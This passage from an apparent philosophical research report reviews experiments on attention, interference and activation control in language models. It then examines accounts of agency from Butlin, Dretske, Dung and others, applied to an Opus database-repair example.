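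Telling the models to forget earlier updates improved accuracy by less than ten percentage points at 100 updates, and the errors then clustered around values that came just before the instruction. The models could still fail to retrieve the answers when their output correctly placed them at the end of the list. A made-up exchange inserted partway through the updates helped more. In it, a user asked for the current values and the assistant supplied some, and the remaining updates then followed as a new task. With this exchange, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well after 150 updates as it otherwise did after 30 to 45. The format of the conversation had more effect on what the models selected than a plain instruction to forget, which counts against flexible control in the models of early 2025.

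*LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) compares proactive interference with retroactive interference, in which new information disrupts memory of the old. Proactive interference did more damage in all 39 models tested, the reverse of the usual pattern in people. Over 97% of wrong answers showed no sign of uncertainty, so a user could not have told that the model had selected an outdated value.

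### What failure and success show

People also make errors on these tests. In the human data that Hou and colleagues used, 7.5% of responses to incongruent Stroop items were wrong, but this does not show that those people lack attentional control. A failure is evidence against attentional control only if the system understood the instruction and could do the task without the conflict. Even then, the failure may show only a limit on how much conflict the system can handle.

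A model can recognise a task and still make errors on it. *AI fails classic attention test*, in PNAS Nexus, describes a conversation in which researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet an image of ten incongruent words and no instructions. The model recognised the Stroop task and matched the words with colours, but got only seven of the ten right.

The model could recognise the task because the Stroop test is famous and presumably appeared in its training data. Any current model will have the same advantage, and Hou and colleagues did not check whether their models had seen the published test materials. Familiarity makes a good score harder to interpret, since a model might have learned how such items usually end without being able to follow an unfamiliar instruction.

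Human-like interference does not show that a system attends as people do. In *How the Stroop Effect Arises from Optimal Response Times*, Prabhakaran, Grasemann and colleagues (2025) built a small network with one map for colours and another for words. It was slower and made more errors when the word and colour conflicted, as a side effect of optimising its response times. People also tend to do better on a conflicting item if the previous item conflicted too. *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* (2025) looks for this effect in models but warns that a conflicting item may simply make the task clearer.

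Patel thinks that a model that succeeded through more training would still lack general control, because it would have learned to suppress one habit through exposure. But people also have to learn to control their attention, and whether a system has a functional capacity does not depend on how it acquired it. The important question is whether the model learned the answers to one type of item or learned to let instructions determine what it selects, since only the second would carry over to rules it had never practised.

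### Changing the rules

Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, tested models on made-up rules. One prompt says that a glossary defines "doctor" as "forest" and asks for a word related to "doctor" using only the glossary. The correct answer is "forest", while the familiar meaning suggests "hospital". A control prompt replaces "doctor" with a word that has weaker associations, such as "class", and leaves both possible answers the same. Wang measured the model's preference for the correct answer as:

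S = log P(forest) − log P(hospital)

For a small Gemma model, S was 16.78 in the control and 8.03 with "doctor". The odds in favour of "forest" were about 19 million to one in the control and about 3,000 to one when the familiar meaning competed. The model followed the new rule both times, so accuracy alone would have hidden the effect of the old meaning. All 11 small open models that Wang tested showed interference on average. The interference was generally greater when the familiar association was stronger, except when the new meaning was the opposite of the old one.

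Reversing the instructions would help expose shortcuts. An experimenter could give a model every item twice, asking once for the word and once for the ink colour, and count only the pairs where both answers were right. A model that always gave the ink colour would get half the answers right but none of the pairs, and one that guessed between the two colours would get about a quarter of the pairs. A harder version would ask for the opposite of what an item shows, which GY could not do with stimuli in his blind field.

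The task can also change partway through. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, people sort cards by number, shape or colour, and must work out the rule from feedback on whether each choice was right. The rule then changes without warning. Healthy adults get about 77% of the cards right. In the text version that de Langis and colleagues used, the six models without extra reasoning scored between 12% and 52%, depending on the model and the prompt. Few of their errors came from sticking to the previous rule. Mostly they had failed to work out any rule, so the results are weak evidence about whether they could switch rules.

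An experimenter could isolate the effect of switching tasks by announcing the change. After the model has named the ink colors of twenty words, the experimenter would tell it to read the words instead, and compare its next answers with those from a list that required reading from the start. In the switched list, the model's earlier answers would conflict with the new instruction.

The database task would allow a similar test. Once Opus had started repairing the log, the user could ask it to save the kernel's version number instead, in a location mentioned only in the remark it had ignored. If Opus went back to that remark and used it, it would have kept the information available at low priority and given it more influence in response to the new request, as Watzl's account requires. The user could also test Opus's goals by outcome devaluation, telling it that the missing records had become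 worthless.

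## Tests of control over internal processing

If Opus went back to the remark it had ignored, we would know that it had kept the information available, but not how much priority the information had in the meantime. Researchers have to look inside the model to find that out. A person can hold a phone number in mind while talking about something else, without revealing it in the conversation. Recent experiments test whether language models can do something similar on request, by measuring what a model represents while it writes about an unrelated subject.

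### Thinking about aquariums

The basic experiment comes from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), which Anthropic, the maker of Claude, first published in 2025. The experimenter asks the model to copy a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". To check whether the model is thinking about aquariums, the experimenter needs a way to recognise that concept in its activations, the vectors that its layers compute at each token.

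The experimenter first gives the model the prompt "Tell me about aquariums" and records the activation, h, just before it answers. Doing the same for many other words and subtracting their average removes whatever all such prompts have in common:

v = h(aquariums) − average of h(other words)

The vector v is the direction that stands for aquariums. The model then copies the sentence, and the experimenter calculates how closely the activation at each token lines up with v. Lindsey used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles:

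cosine = (h · v) / (|h| |v|)

Here h · v is the dot product, the same operation attention heads use to compare queries with keys, and |h| and |v| are the lengths of the two vectors. If each vector had only two numbers, h = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0) would have a cosine of 3/5, or 0.6. The experimenter compares copies made under the instructions "think about aquariums" and "don't think about aquariums". The copied sentence is the same in both, so any difference must come from the prompt.

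Lindsey tested nine Claude models, from Haiku 3 to Opus 4.1. All represented a word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to. Even when told not to, most still represented it more strongly than unrelated words. In Opus 4.1 the representation faded by the final layer, so it had almost no effect on what the model wrote. In the Claude 3 models it lasted through the final layer, which Lindsey compares to an impulse to say the word.

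Positive and negative wording might produce this gap without any instruction. Lindsey therefore tried prompts that only mentioned aquariums, such as a statement that aquariums do or do not exist, and the gap shrank or disappeared. Promising the model a reward if it thought about aquariums worked about as well as telling it to, but promising it a reward if the user thought about them did not. The effect therefore depends on who is supposed to do the thinking. Lindsey cautions that the effect may not require introspection, and that the model probably uses much the same mechanism to talk about aquariums.

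This resembles a priority structure in Watzl's sense, with the sentence ranked above the aquariums. Wu's condition is harder to apply, because a thought that does not affect the output does not guide anything the whole system does.

### Twenty-five more models

Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment with 25 open-weight models of 4 billion to 744 billion parameters. They measured how far each activation extends along v instead of its cosine with v, so the result depends on the activation's strength as well as its direction. For example, if v is (1, 0), doubling an activation from (3, 4) to (6, 8) leaves the cosine at 0.6 but increases the distance along v from 3 to 6.

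Every model could strengthen its representation of a concept on request. Nearly all could represent the concept more strongly as the requested intensity rose from 1 to 4 out of 4. Models could also concentrate the concept in a particular part of the sentence, most reliably the end. Telling them not to think about the concept generally reduced the representation to its level without any instruction, but no lower. No model could confine the concept to a layer specified in the prompt.

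Kowalski and colleagues combined six such measures into a score from 0 to 1, and the models ranged from 0.059 to 0.538. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, scored highest, and within most families the newer models scored lower. Lindsey had similarly found a larger gap in older Claude models. A low score could mean that a model can't hold a concept in mind when asked, or that it gives this request less weight than the request to copy the sentence exactly.

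Copying is easy, so Kowalski and colleagues also had Gemma 3 27B factor polynomials while thinking about a concept. Its accuracy fell from 96% on the easiest problems to 11% on the hardest. The concept was still detectable, but the effect weakened as the problems got harder and was not clearly above zero on the hardest ones. Thinking about the concept did not make the answers worse.

### Silent arithmetic

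A test of control provides stronger evidence when the model represents something absent from its prompt, because a model that represents aquariums after reading "aquariums" might only be repeating what it read. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", its activations represented "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven". The prompt contained neither number, so the model had done the calculation while copying the sentence.

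To read the activations, they used a tool called the Jacobian lens. It estimates how a small change in the activation at one layer would affect the final layer, averaged over a thousand texts:

J = average of ∂h(final layer) / ∂h(earlier layer)

The lens multiplies an activation by J and converts the result into scores for words. These scores show which words the activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later, so the lens finds only content that the model could put into words.

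The same experiments also show that this control can be crude. Without an instruction, the target concept almost never appeared in the lens. When the model was told to ignore the concept, it sometimes appeared, though much less often than when the model was told to concentrate on it. In some tests, mentioning the concept had almost as much effect as asking the model to focus on it. This is compatible with Lindsey's controls, which compared positive and negative wordings, because a mention could strengthen the concept equally in both.

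Another of their experiments is closer to the database task, because nobody told the model what to think about. Sonnet 4.5 read the same passage after being asked to predict either the next word or that word's part of speech. It correctly predicted an adjective both times, but "adjective" appeared in the lens during the passage only when the question was about parts of speech. The question had changed how the model represented identical text, as Henry's account of attention requires. An experimenter could check in the same way whether the user's request changes how Opus represents the remark about the log.

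### Trying not to think of something

In 1987 the psychologist Daniel Wegner and colleagues asked people not to think about a white bear and found that the thought kept returning. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, looked for a counterpart in language models. They told Llama 3.1 8B to avoid 17 kinds of concept and kept only the runs in which it never named them. They then used a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, to estimate how likely the concept was to be present.

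When Ramnauth and Scassellati averaged the activations across the text, the probe's estimate was up to 0.632 higher (on a scale from 0 to 1) than when nothing had brought up the concept. But that text includes the instruction that names the concept, and a model has to represent a word to understand an instruction to avoid it. Activations at the last token are better evidence, and there the increase reached 0.278 in an early layer and then faded, as expected if later layers reduce a concept's influence. They also found that the forbidden concept still affected what the model wrote. For instance, a model told not to mention knives might still write about chopping boards.

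These results show that avoiding a word is different from removing it from the model's processing. They are weaker evidence that the model lacks control, because a person avoiding a subject in conversation also has to keep track of what not to say. Similarly, people told not to think of a white bear have trouble complying, but this is not usually taken to mean that they have no control over their attention.

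### Control without being told the target

In the tests so far, the model was told what to think about. Neurofeedback, a technique from neuroscience, tests whether a subject can work this out by trial and error. A person might watch a circle whose size depends on their brain activity and try to make it larger without knowing what its size measures. With practice, people can learn to do this.

Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) adapted the method to Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*. They gave each model sentences whose labels depended on its own activations, for example along a direction that separates moral from immoral behaviour. When they asked the model to write a new sentence for a particular label, its activations shifted towards values that matched that label.

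But the model could have noticed that the sentences with one label were all about kindness and written another like them. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) therefore had four models repeat the same sentence 50 times, with only a score from 0 to 100 as feedback after each attempt. The activations tended to drift upwards whether the score rewarded an increase, rewarded a decrease or was random. Of 120 comparisons, 45 showed a reliable difference in the right direction, but every effect was less than half a standard deviation and the pattern varied between models and kinds of content.

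*Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether access to its own activations helps a model control them, beyond its general skill at the task. A model wrote sentences to raise or lower a score based on the activations of the model reading them, which was either itself or another model. If access helped, a model should move its own score more than an equally skilled outsider could. Gemma-4-31B moved its own score by 24 points and Qwen3.5-27B by 11, on a scale where 100 points cover 98% of ordinary sentences. Both moved other models' scores by similar amounts, so there was no sign that access had helped them.

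Next, the software supplied the same sentence at every turn, so a model could change its score only by processing that sentence differently. Baldelli and colleagues measured each change against sessions with random scores and then calculated:

control = change when told to raise the score − change when told to lower it

Control is the change in score under one instruction minus the change under the other, which cancels out any drift common to both. If the score rose by 1.2 points under one and 0.3 under the other, control would be 0.9. After 30 turns, only three of the ten models showed any control: Qwen3.5-27B (1.8 points), Qwen3.6-27B (1.1) and Gemma-4-31B (0.4). The other seven were within 0.2 points of zero.

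This is evidence of control by feedback, but very little of it. Baldelli and colleagues acknowledge that random scores might affect a model differently under the two instructions. Most of their 42 measures were also deliberately hard to connect with anything in the text, so models may have much better control over concepts they can name. Since the largest model had 32 billion parameters, we can infer little from the experiment about models like Opus.

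### A model of one's own attention

A system needs feedback about its own state to correct itself. The neuroscientist Michael Graziano applies this idea to attention. According to *The attention schema theory* (2015), the brain computes a simplified model of its own attention, and people's reports of being aware of things come from this model. This attention schema resembles the body schema, the brain's rough model of where the limbs are, which helps control movement.

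Researchers can test attention schema theory's predictions about control without accepting its claims about awareness. In *Attention Schema in Neural Agents*, Liu, Bolotta and colleagues (2023) use the theory to predict that a system without an attention schema can still attend but will control its attention less well, and that a system with one will be better at working out what others are attending to.

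In *The attention schema theory in a neural network agent*, Wilterson and Graziano (2021) tested the first prediction with a simple game. A ball, shown as one black square, falls through a grid in which random noise keeps turning other squares black. The agent has a paddle to catch the ball and a movable attention window that removes the noise inside it. They also gave the agent a schema that always showed the window's position. An agent that lacked the schema from the start had trouble learning the game.

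Since they had built the schema in, this left open whether an agent would develop one. Piefke, Doerig and colleagues (2024), in *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema*, gave the agent a second grid containing a square that the agent could move independently of the window. A catch scored 2 points and a miss scored −2, so an agent averaging r points caught the ball in (r + 2)/4 of trials. The trained agent averaged 1.73 points, catching about 93% of balls. After a similar amount of training, an agent without the extra square averaged −0.84, catching about 29%.

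The agent had learned to use the square to keep track of its window. A separate network could work out the window's position 60% of the time from the agent's view of the game and 81% of the time when it also saw the square. The square did not copy the window's movements exactly, but an agent with an exact copy did no better. The square was most useful at moderate levels of noise. When noise filled everything outside the window, the window was obvious without the square.

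These results support the theory's claim about control, though only in a system whose attention is a window that engineers designed. Piefke and colleagues had also removed the original agent's memory of earlier frames, so the square may have helped partly by serving as a memory. *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks* (Farrell, Ziman and Graziano, 2024) used networks closer to a language model. It compared image-sorting networks that had only transformer attention with ones that also fed their attention into a small recurrent network serving as a schema.

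Normandale, Afsharnia and colleagues (2026), in *Frontiers of Self-Attention and Artificial Consciousness*, argue that such self-models deserve a research programme in current AI. Engineers can build, inspect and interfere with them, and attention has a role in several leading theories of consciousness. They propose finding a part of a model that seems to represent the model's attention, changing it, and testing whether both the model's priorities and its reports about them shift as predicted. They cite all four schema experiments as showing better cooperation, but this is wrong for the ball-catching agents, which worked alone.

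Normandale and colleagues call their proposal a test for consciousness, but say that modelling one's own attention is not sufficient for phenomenal consciousness. The test would be more useful for finding out whether a model monitors its own priorities. The experiments with aquariums cannot establish this, because a model could follow the instruction without representing whether it had succeeded. Gurnee and colleagues found a possible sign of such monitoring. When a model failed to suppress a thought, the word "damn" sometimes appeared in the lens. That signal would count as control only if it also helped the model suppress the thought.

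### Self-regulation without a mind

A sceptic can object that self-monitoring and self-regulation are too common to be a sign of anything mental. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) describe metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking, as a loop of monitoring and control in *Metacognition in LLMs*, and find no clear definition of it for language models. A laptop has a similar loop if it measures its own temperature and slows its processor when it gets too hot. Its operating system also keeps a list of running programs, ranks them by priority and moves one up if it has waited too long. Piefke's agent learned to track its own attention with a network of only four layers.

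A related objection applies to tests of models' reports, in which experimenters add a concept to a model's activations and ask whether it notices anything. According to *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Singh and colleagues think that a model that does may only be detecting that something is abnormal, and they want evidence of a separate process that represents the model's own states. Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an internal change is introspection if the report depends on the change, does not rely on reading the model's own output, and does not just translate the change directly into words. These conditions exclude some shortcuts, but computer memory that detects and reports its own errors arguably meets all three, so the reply does not show that introspection in this sense is mental.

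Someone could accept this and say that laptops also regulate themselves, only more simply. A functional attribution allows that, because it does not have to describe something that only minds have. But then we would learn very little about a language model by discovering that it regulates itself.

A better reply appeals to flexibility, which also separated the bee from the earthworm. An operating system ranks programs by a few fixed rules, whatever the programs are about. A language model can represent almost any concept a user names, at a requested strength and in a requested part of a sentence, while doing another task. This is a difference of degree, and much of it comes from the model's command of language, but Watzl thinks the function of attention is to provide this kind of flexibility. The objection does succeed against the view that self-regulation is sufficient for attention. In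 a system that already selects information to suit its task, though, self-regulation is evidence of how well the system controls that selection.

### Control or a learned response

A model's ability to think about aquariums on request is learned. Kowalski and colleagues followed two Olmo models through training and found that their scores rose from between 0.09 and 0.23 early on to about 0.4 at the end, although no stage of training taught this skill directly. As with the Stroop task, having to learn a skill does not rule out control. Being prompted does not rule it out either, since a volunteer who holds something in mind at an experimenter's request is still controlling their own thoughts.

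Whether a model is exercising control depends on how the instruction has its effect. If you read the word "elephant", you will probably think of one without exercising any control. Something similar explains some of the effect in language models, since merely mentioning a concept also has an effect. But it can't explain all of it, because models also adjust how strongly they represent a concept, respond to a reward for thinking about it, and do sums whose answers are not in the prompt. In these cases the instruction sets a task, and the task determines what the model represents.

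This is the kind of control by the system that a functional attribution of attention requires, because the model's own processing turns the request into a change in its priorities. There is much less evidence that models monitor the result and correct it, as people do when they notice their minds wandering. The best evidence from neurofeedback is a shift of less than two points in a hundred. Jennings's account, on which the subject itself must direct attention, may require this kind of correction.

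An experimenter could test for such control by weakening the representation of aquariums while the model copies the sentence. If the representation recovered at the next token, that would be weak evidence, because the model can use the instruction again at every token. A more informative test would subtract the same amount at every token and check whether the model compensates by representing aquariums more strongly than it otherwise would, as a thermostat runs the heating longer when a window is open.

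## What a system must do to count as an agent

AI researchers often use "agent" for anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them. By this standard, the least demanding one, a thermostat is an agent because it measures the temperature and switches on the heating. So are a car's cruise control and every language agent. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook adds a criterion for rational agents, under which an agent should choose the action it expects to score best on some measure of performance, given what it has perceived so far. Engineers can use this criterion to judge how well an agent chooses, but not to decide whether something is an agent. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner say that whether "agent" is a misnomer for systems built on language models depends largely on how "thick" a notion of agency one has.

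### Treating a system as if it had goals

Dennett's intentional stance requires slightly more. On this view, a system has a goal if attributing the goal helps us predict, understand or control its behaviour, and it needs no particular kind of internal state. Dung uses this as the lowest level of goal-directedness. A pocket calculator doesn't reach it, because it doesn't keep seeking or restoring any state of the world, and saying that it wants correct answers adds nothing to saying that it does sums. A chess program does, because someone who knows nothing about its code can anticipate its moves by assuming that it wants to capture the queen. So does a bacterium, which reliably avoids harmful substances. Dung adds that these goals are objective patterns in behaviour, which exist whether or not anyone notices them.

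Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, starts from the intentional stance and adds that a system has agency to the extent that it adapts robustly, across many environments, to achieve coherent goals. Ward treats the two standards as essentially the same, but the second is harder to meet. Describing a chess program as wanting the queen is useful, even though the program can do nothing outside chess. Language models, by contrast, can work in almost any setting, but an irrelevant detail in the prompt may change their behaviour.

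Neither version of the intentional stance explains why a system behaves as it does. If we predict that Opus will repair the log because it wants the missing records, the prediction will succeed even if the repair is only a habit. The stance may still describe Opus well, but we cannot use it to determine whether a desire or a habit caused the repair.

### States that guide behaviour because of what they indicate

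Fred Dretske held that an action is behaviour governed by thought. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) sets out Dretske's conditions for this. An internal state of the system must correlate with some feature of the environment. The system must learn to produce an output when it is in that state, and it must learn this partly because of the correlation.

A bird that learns to eat red pellets meets all of these. Its visual system enters a certain state when a red pellet is in view. Pecking then gets the bird something good to eat, so it learns to peck whenever it is in that state. The state now causes pecking because it indicates a red pellet, and for Dretske this makes it a belief that there is a red pellet ahead.

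A thermostat has a state that correlates with the cold and turns on the heating, but the manufacturer connected that state to the heating. Dretske also discusses the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Some state of the plant must track the season, but evolution connected that state to the colour change. Dennett objected that it isn't clear why learning should matter, when design and evolution can produce the same connection.

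One answer is that learning makes the behaviour the system's own. In *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, Räz (2016) argues that an agent must control its actions, and that learning is how this control passes from the designers to the agent. Räz's example is a simple program that defends a line against an attacker. The attacker shows an arrow before each move, and the program has to learn what the arrows mean. The program doesn't represent reasons or intentions. If the designers had programmed the meanings in, its successful blocks would have been their achievement. This is a good reason to value learning, but it doesn't fully answer Dennett. Nobody designs an animal's instincts, so it is odd to say that they belong to someone else.

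Butlin objects that Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories by supervised learning. After training, some pattern of activity in the network correlates with pictures of pandas and causes the network to output "panda". Training made the pattern cause that output because the pattern correlates with pandas. AlexNet therefore meets Dretske's conditions, although it does not seem to pursue anything. Butlin compares it to a heart, which has a function and can perform it well or badly without being an agent.

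### Learning from what outputs bring about

Butlin contrasts AlexNet with DQN, a 2015 system that learned to play Atari games by reinforcement learning. AlexNet was trained on pictures labelled with the right answers, and its own answers had no effect on which picture came next. DQN received the pixels on the screen and the changes in its score, and its outputs were the moves a human player could make. Its training didn't include the right moves, and each move it made affected the pixels it received next. A move that scored nothing could still be necessary to reach a part of the game where DQN could score highly.

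DQN learned such moves by a method called Q-learning. It keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward that will follow from taking action a in situation s. After each action it corrects the estimate in the direction of this error:

error = R + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward the system has just received, s′ is the new situation, a′ is the action the system currently rates highest there, and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less.

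Suppose a system plays a game in which opening the left door earns 1 point and ends the game, while opening the right door earns nothing but leads to a room with a lever worth 10 points. All the estimates start at zero, γ is 0.9 and, for simplicity, the system corrects the whole error at once. The first time it pulls the lever, the error is 10 + 0 − 0, so the lever's value becomes 10. The next time it opens the right door, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0, so that door's value becomes 9. The left door's value never exceeds 1. From then on the system prefers the right door, even though opening it earns no points, because it leads to the lever.

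Butlin treats sensitivity to instrumental value as the mark of agency. A system has this sensitivity if it produces some of its outputs selectively because of a learning process that uses information about how outputs change later inputs, and that works to increase reward over a whole course of interaction. In this report, "minimal agency" means having this sensitivity. A minimal agent does not have to represent the future. One method Butlin accepts records how much reward followed each action and averages the results, without representing which situations the actions led to.

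The standard excludes several systems that look like agents. A robot that follows a pre-programmed route through a maze makes each turn in order to reach the next, but it fails because it has learned nothing. A program that learns which of several slot machines pays best fails because its choices never change the situation it faces. Räz's defender would also fail if its moves didn't affect which arrow came next, so Räz and Butlin may disagree about whether it is an agent, even though both require learning.

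Butlin also excludes mimics. If engineers know what DQN would do in every situation, they can train a second network by supervised learning to do the same. The mimic's moves are just as useful, but only DQN's training was sensitive to their usefulness. Butlin counts DQN as an agent even after engineers freeze its weights, because its moves still result from that training.

This is the most questionable part of the account. Training could in principle give the mimic exactly the same weights as DQN, and then two networks with identical internal workings would differ in agency. Butlin also accepts that "swampman", a perfect copy of an adult human that forms by chance in a swamp, would not be an agent at first because it has no history of learning. Butlin's reason is that having a goal means being subject to a standard of success, and a system's history sets that standard, just as natural selection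 gives the heart the function of pumping blood.

Butlin adds that it would be hard to separate DQN from AlexNet by present causes alone, since neither does much reasoning before it responds. But DQN's outputs, unlike AlexNet's, depend on estimates of future score, and that is a present difference. This reply is weaker for systems trained by reinforcement without such estimates. Still, a functional attribution concerns the causal role that a system's states play now, so on that approach history is better treated as evidence about how a system works than as part of what makes it an agent.

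### Prediction first, reinforcement later

Language models are a hard case for Butlin's distinction because engineers train them in both ways. In 2022 Butlin held that a model trained only to predict text is not an agent. During that training, the text supplies the correct next word, and the model's guesses have no effect on what it reads next. When people later use the model to write, each word it produces becomes part of its input, so it would benefit from choosing words for their effects, but its training did not teach it to do this.

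By 2024, Butlin had softened this verdict and considered plain language models a borderline case, according to *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of lecture slides on Butlin's later work. The reason is that a model can also learn from the text in its prompt, without any change to its weights. A model that does this systematically enough may learn during a conversation which outputs serve a goal.

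On the later view, chatbots trained on human ratings are agents in a limited sense. Their training usually rewards a complete response to one prompt. If we treat the response as a single output, nothing follows it, and the chatbot resembles the program that chooses between slot machines. If we treat each token as an output, early tokens change what the model can write later, and training reinforces them for their contribution to the finished response. The chatbot then learns instrumental behaviour within a response but not across a conversation, so it might learn to set out a calculation before giving the answer, but not to ask a question now in order to give better advice later.

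Most training of language agents has gone beyond this. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check is now the dominant way to build reasoning models and agentic systems. On tasks with many steps, this is the kind of learning Butlin had in mind, because the agent issues a command, receives a result that depends on it, and gets a reward only if the whole attempt succeeds.

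In one experiment, *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) trained some copies of small open models to imitate a teacher's actions in games the teacher had won. It trained other copies by reinforcement learning, based on whether their own games ended well. In Butlin's sense, the imitators are mimics and the others are agents. If an imitator and a reinforced model played identically, their behaviour would not show which was the agent.

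A newer training method makes it harder to tell an agent from a mimic. Rewarding only the final outcome makes it hard to tell which steps led to it, so engineers sometimes score each step. *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning* (2026) did this in three game environments, using programs that could already solve the tasks to check each action. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way did better in all three than one rewarded only for outcomes. This is reinforcement learning, but the solver computes which actions lead to success, and the model needs to learn only which actions pass the solver's check. On Butlin's account, a model with no other reinforcement learning might be closer to a mimic, even though it plays better than the model rewarded only for outcomes. To establish agency, we therefore need to know whether the model learned from the effects of its actions, not only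 that it was trained by reinforcement learning.

Butlin says that a system becomes an agent gradually, as the right kind of learning explains more of its outputs. To test how much reinforcement explains Opus's behavior, researchers could run the database task on versions saved before and after reinforcement. If only the later version repaired the log, reinforcement would help explain the repair. If both did, the habit may have come from learning to predict text, although reinforcement could still have preserved the habit because it worked.

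Even a clear result would not show what Opus was trying to achieve. Ward notes that a system trained on a reward may not adopt that reward as its goal, and Butlin says the account is not meant to describe what it is to have a goal in mind. Under that account, a well-trained habit can count as an action, so Opus could have minimal agency even if it would have made the repair whether or not anyone still wanted the records.

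### Looking ahead

Some systems choose actions by predicting the results. Butlin's example is R-Max, an algorithm that learns two tables, one recording which situation tends to follow each action and the other recording how much reward each situation brings. Before acting, R-Max calculates the results of every sequence of actions up to a fixed length and takes the first action in the best sequence. In the game with two doors, DQN would have learned only that the right door is worth 9, whereas R-Max would have recorded that the door leads to a room with a lever.

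Butlin (2023) argues in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* that systems which search forward in this way can act for what we may reasonably call reasons. Given the system's goal, the fact that the right door leads to the lever counts in favour of opening it. The system represents this fact and acts on it.

Dung thinks this shows only goal-directed control, as opposed to habit, because a reason has to belong to the agent as a whole. The human brain also calculates the results of possible movements when we reach for a cup, but we can't inspect or reconsider these calculations, and we wouldn't call them our reasons for reaching. Dung therefore proposes that a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons, then endorse or revise them. Dung presents this condition as sufficient and leaves open whether it is necessary. If it were necessary, it would be hard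 to meet for animals and young children, who seem to act for reasons without thinking about them as reasons. Butlin's description of such systems as acting for reasons still seems fair for R-Max, as long as nobody takes it to include reflection.

*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) proposes defining an agent, natural or artificial, by its ability to make counterfactual models of the outcomes of its actions, which represent what would happen if it acted differently. R-Max meets this definition, but DQN doesn't because its estimates contain no information about which situation an action would lead to.

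This proposal admits some systems that Butlin's excludes. A planning program whose designers supplied a model of its environment would qualify because it can compare possible outcomes, but Butlin excludes it because it has learned nothing. The proposal also seems to admit language models easily, because they can describe what would happen if someone deleted a database's log. Butlin points out that predicting the consequences of actions is not enough. A chatbot that can predict a user's reply must also evaluate the possible replies and use the result to select what it writes. The proposal needs the same requirement to serve as a standard for agency. Opus's knowledge of what a repair would do matters only if that knowledge helped produce the command.

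### Several properties that come in degrees

These standards cannot be ranked on a single scale, and Dung's account allows for that. Most of Dung's dimensions have a minimal and a more demanding level. A system is minimally autonomous if it can start acting without being prompted, and highly autonomous if it also relies more on what it has learned than on what its designers built in. Efficacy depends on the role people play. It is absent if the system only gives a person information to act on, low if a person supervises and corrects what it does, and high if it can change the physical world without human help. A person with locked-in syndrome, who can move only their eyes, has little efficacy but is a full agent in other respects.

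Dung adopts Butlin's condition as the minimum for planning, so a system must have learned to be sensitive to instrumental value. Systems that make longer-range plans get a higher rating. The learning requirement fits awkwardly with Dung's view that an account of agency should be neutral about a system's origins, because DQN and its mimic would get different ratings for planning if the ratings depended on their histories.

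One system has more agency than another overall only if it rates at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. Often neither system does. For example, a game-playing program acts continuously without prompting, unlike the database agent, but it affects only a virtual world. Dung still requires some goal-directedness, because the other properties would serve no purpose without it. A robot that chose its movements at random could act without prompting and knock over furniture, but it would not be an agent.

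The profile is more useful than a verdict for deciding how to supervise a system, because efficacy and long-range planning call for different precautions. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) similarly proposes measuring and controlling agency directly, as a property independent of intelligence. But a profile doesn't resolve the earlier disputes. Dung says, for instance, that we can best predict large text-trained models by attributing to them the goal of predicting text accurately. This may work for a model with no further training, but it would be a poor way to predict whether Opus will follow the instruction about the kernel.

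### Beliefs, desires and intentions

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models have the beliefs, desires and intentions that the standard theory of intentional action requires. They find strong evidence that the models have internal representations, which many theories of belief require. In one experiment, researchers trained a small model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without describing the rules or the board. They could then read the contents of each of the board's 64 squares from the model's activations with an error rate of 1.7%.

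A system can represent a board without wanting to win, so Goldstein and Levinstein also look for stable dispositions to act. According to interpretationism, the family of views that includes Dennett's, a system has beliefs and desires if they best explain its behaviour. Coding agents are the strongest case. They divide a task into parts, write code across several files, run tests and revise their plans when something fails. We naturally explain this by saying that the agent believes a function is faulty, wants the tests to pass and intends to rewrite the function.

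Goldstein and Levinstein mention several complications. One is that the agent's goals come from the user. This objection seems weak, since employees also adopt goals from others. Another is that an agent starts each session without memories of earlier ones. But scaffolding can supply a lasting memory, and a person with severe amnesia still has beliefs.

A more serious worry is that the influences on an agent's apparent goals, including its initial training, later training, the developer's instructions and the user's request, may not combine into one set of priorities. Goldstein and Levinstein also think instability may be the greatest threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires, because a small change in wording can produce very different behaviour.

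There are two possible ways to attribute goals to a model whose behavior varies with its prompt. Each conversation may produce a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a poem. This would explain differences between conversations, but not cases where rewording a single request changes what the model tries to do. Alternatively, one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain all the variation. This explanation needs independent evidence, because almost any response could count as an attempt to please someone.

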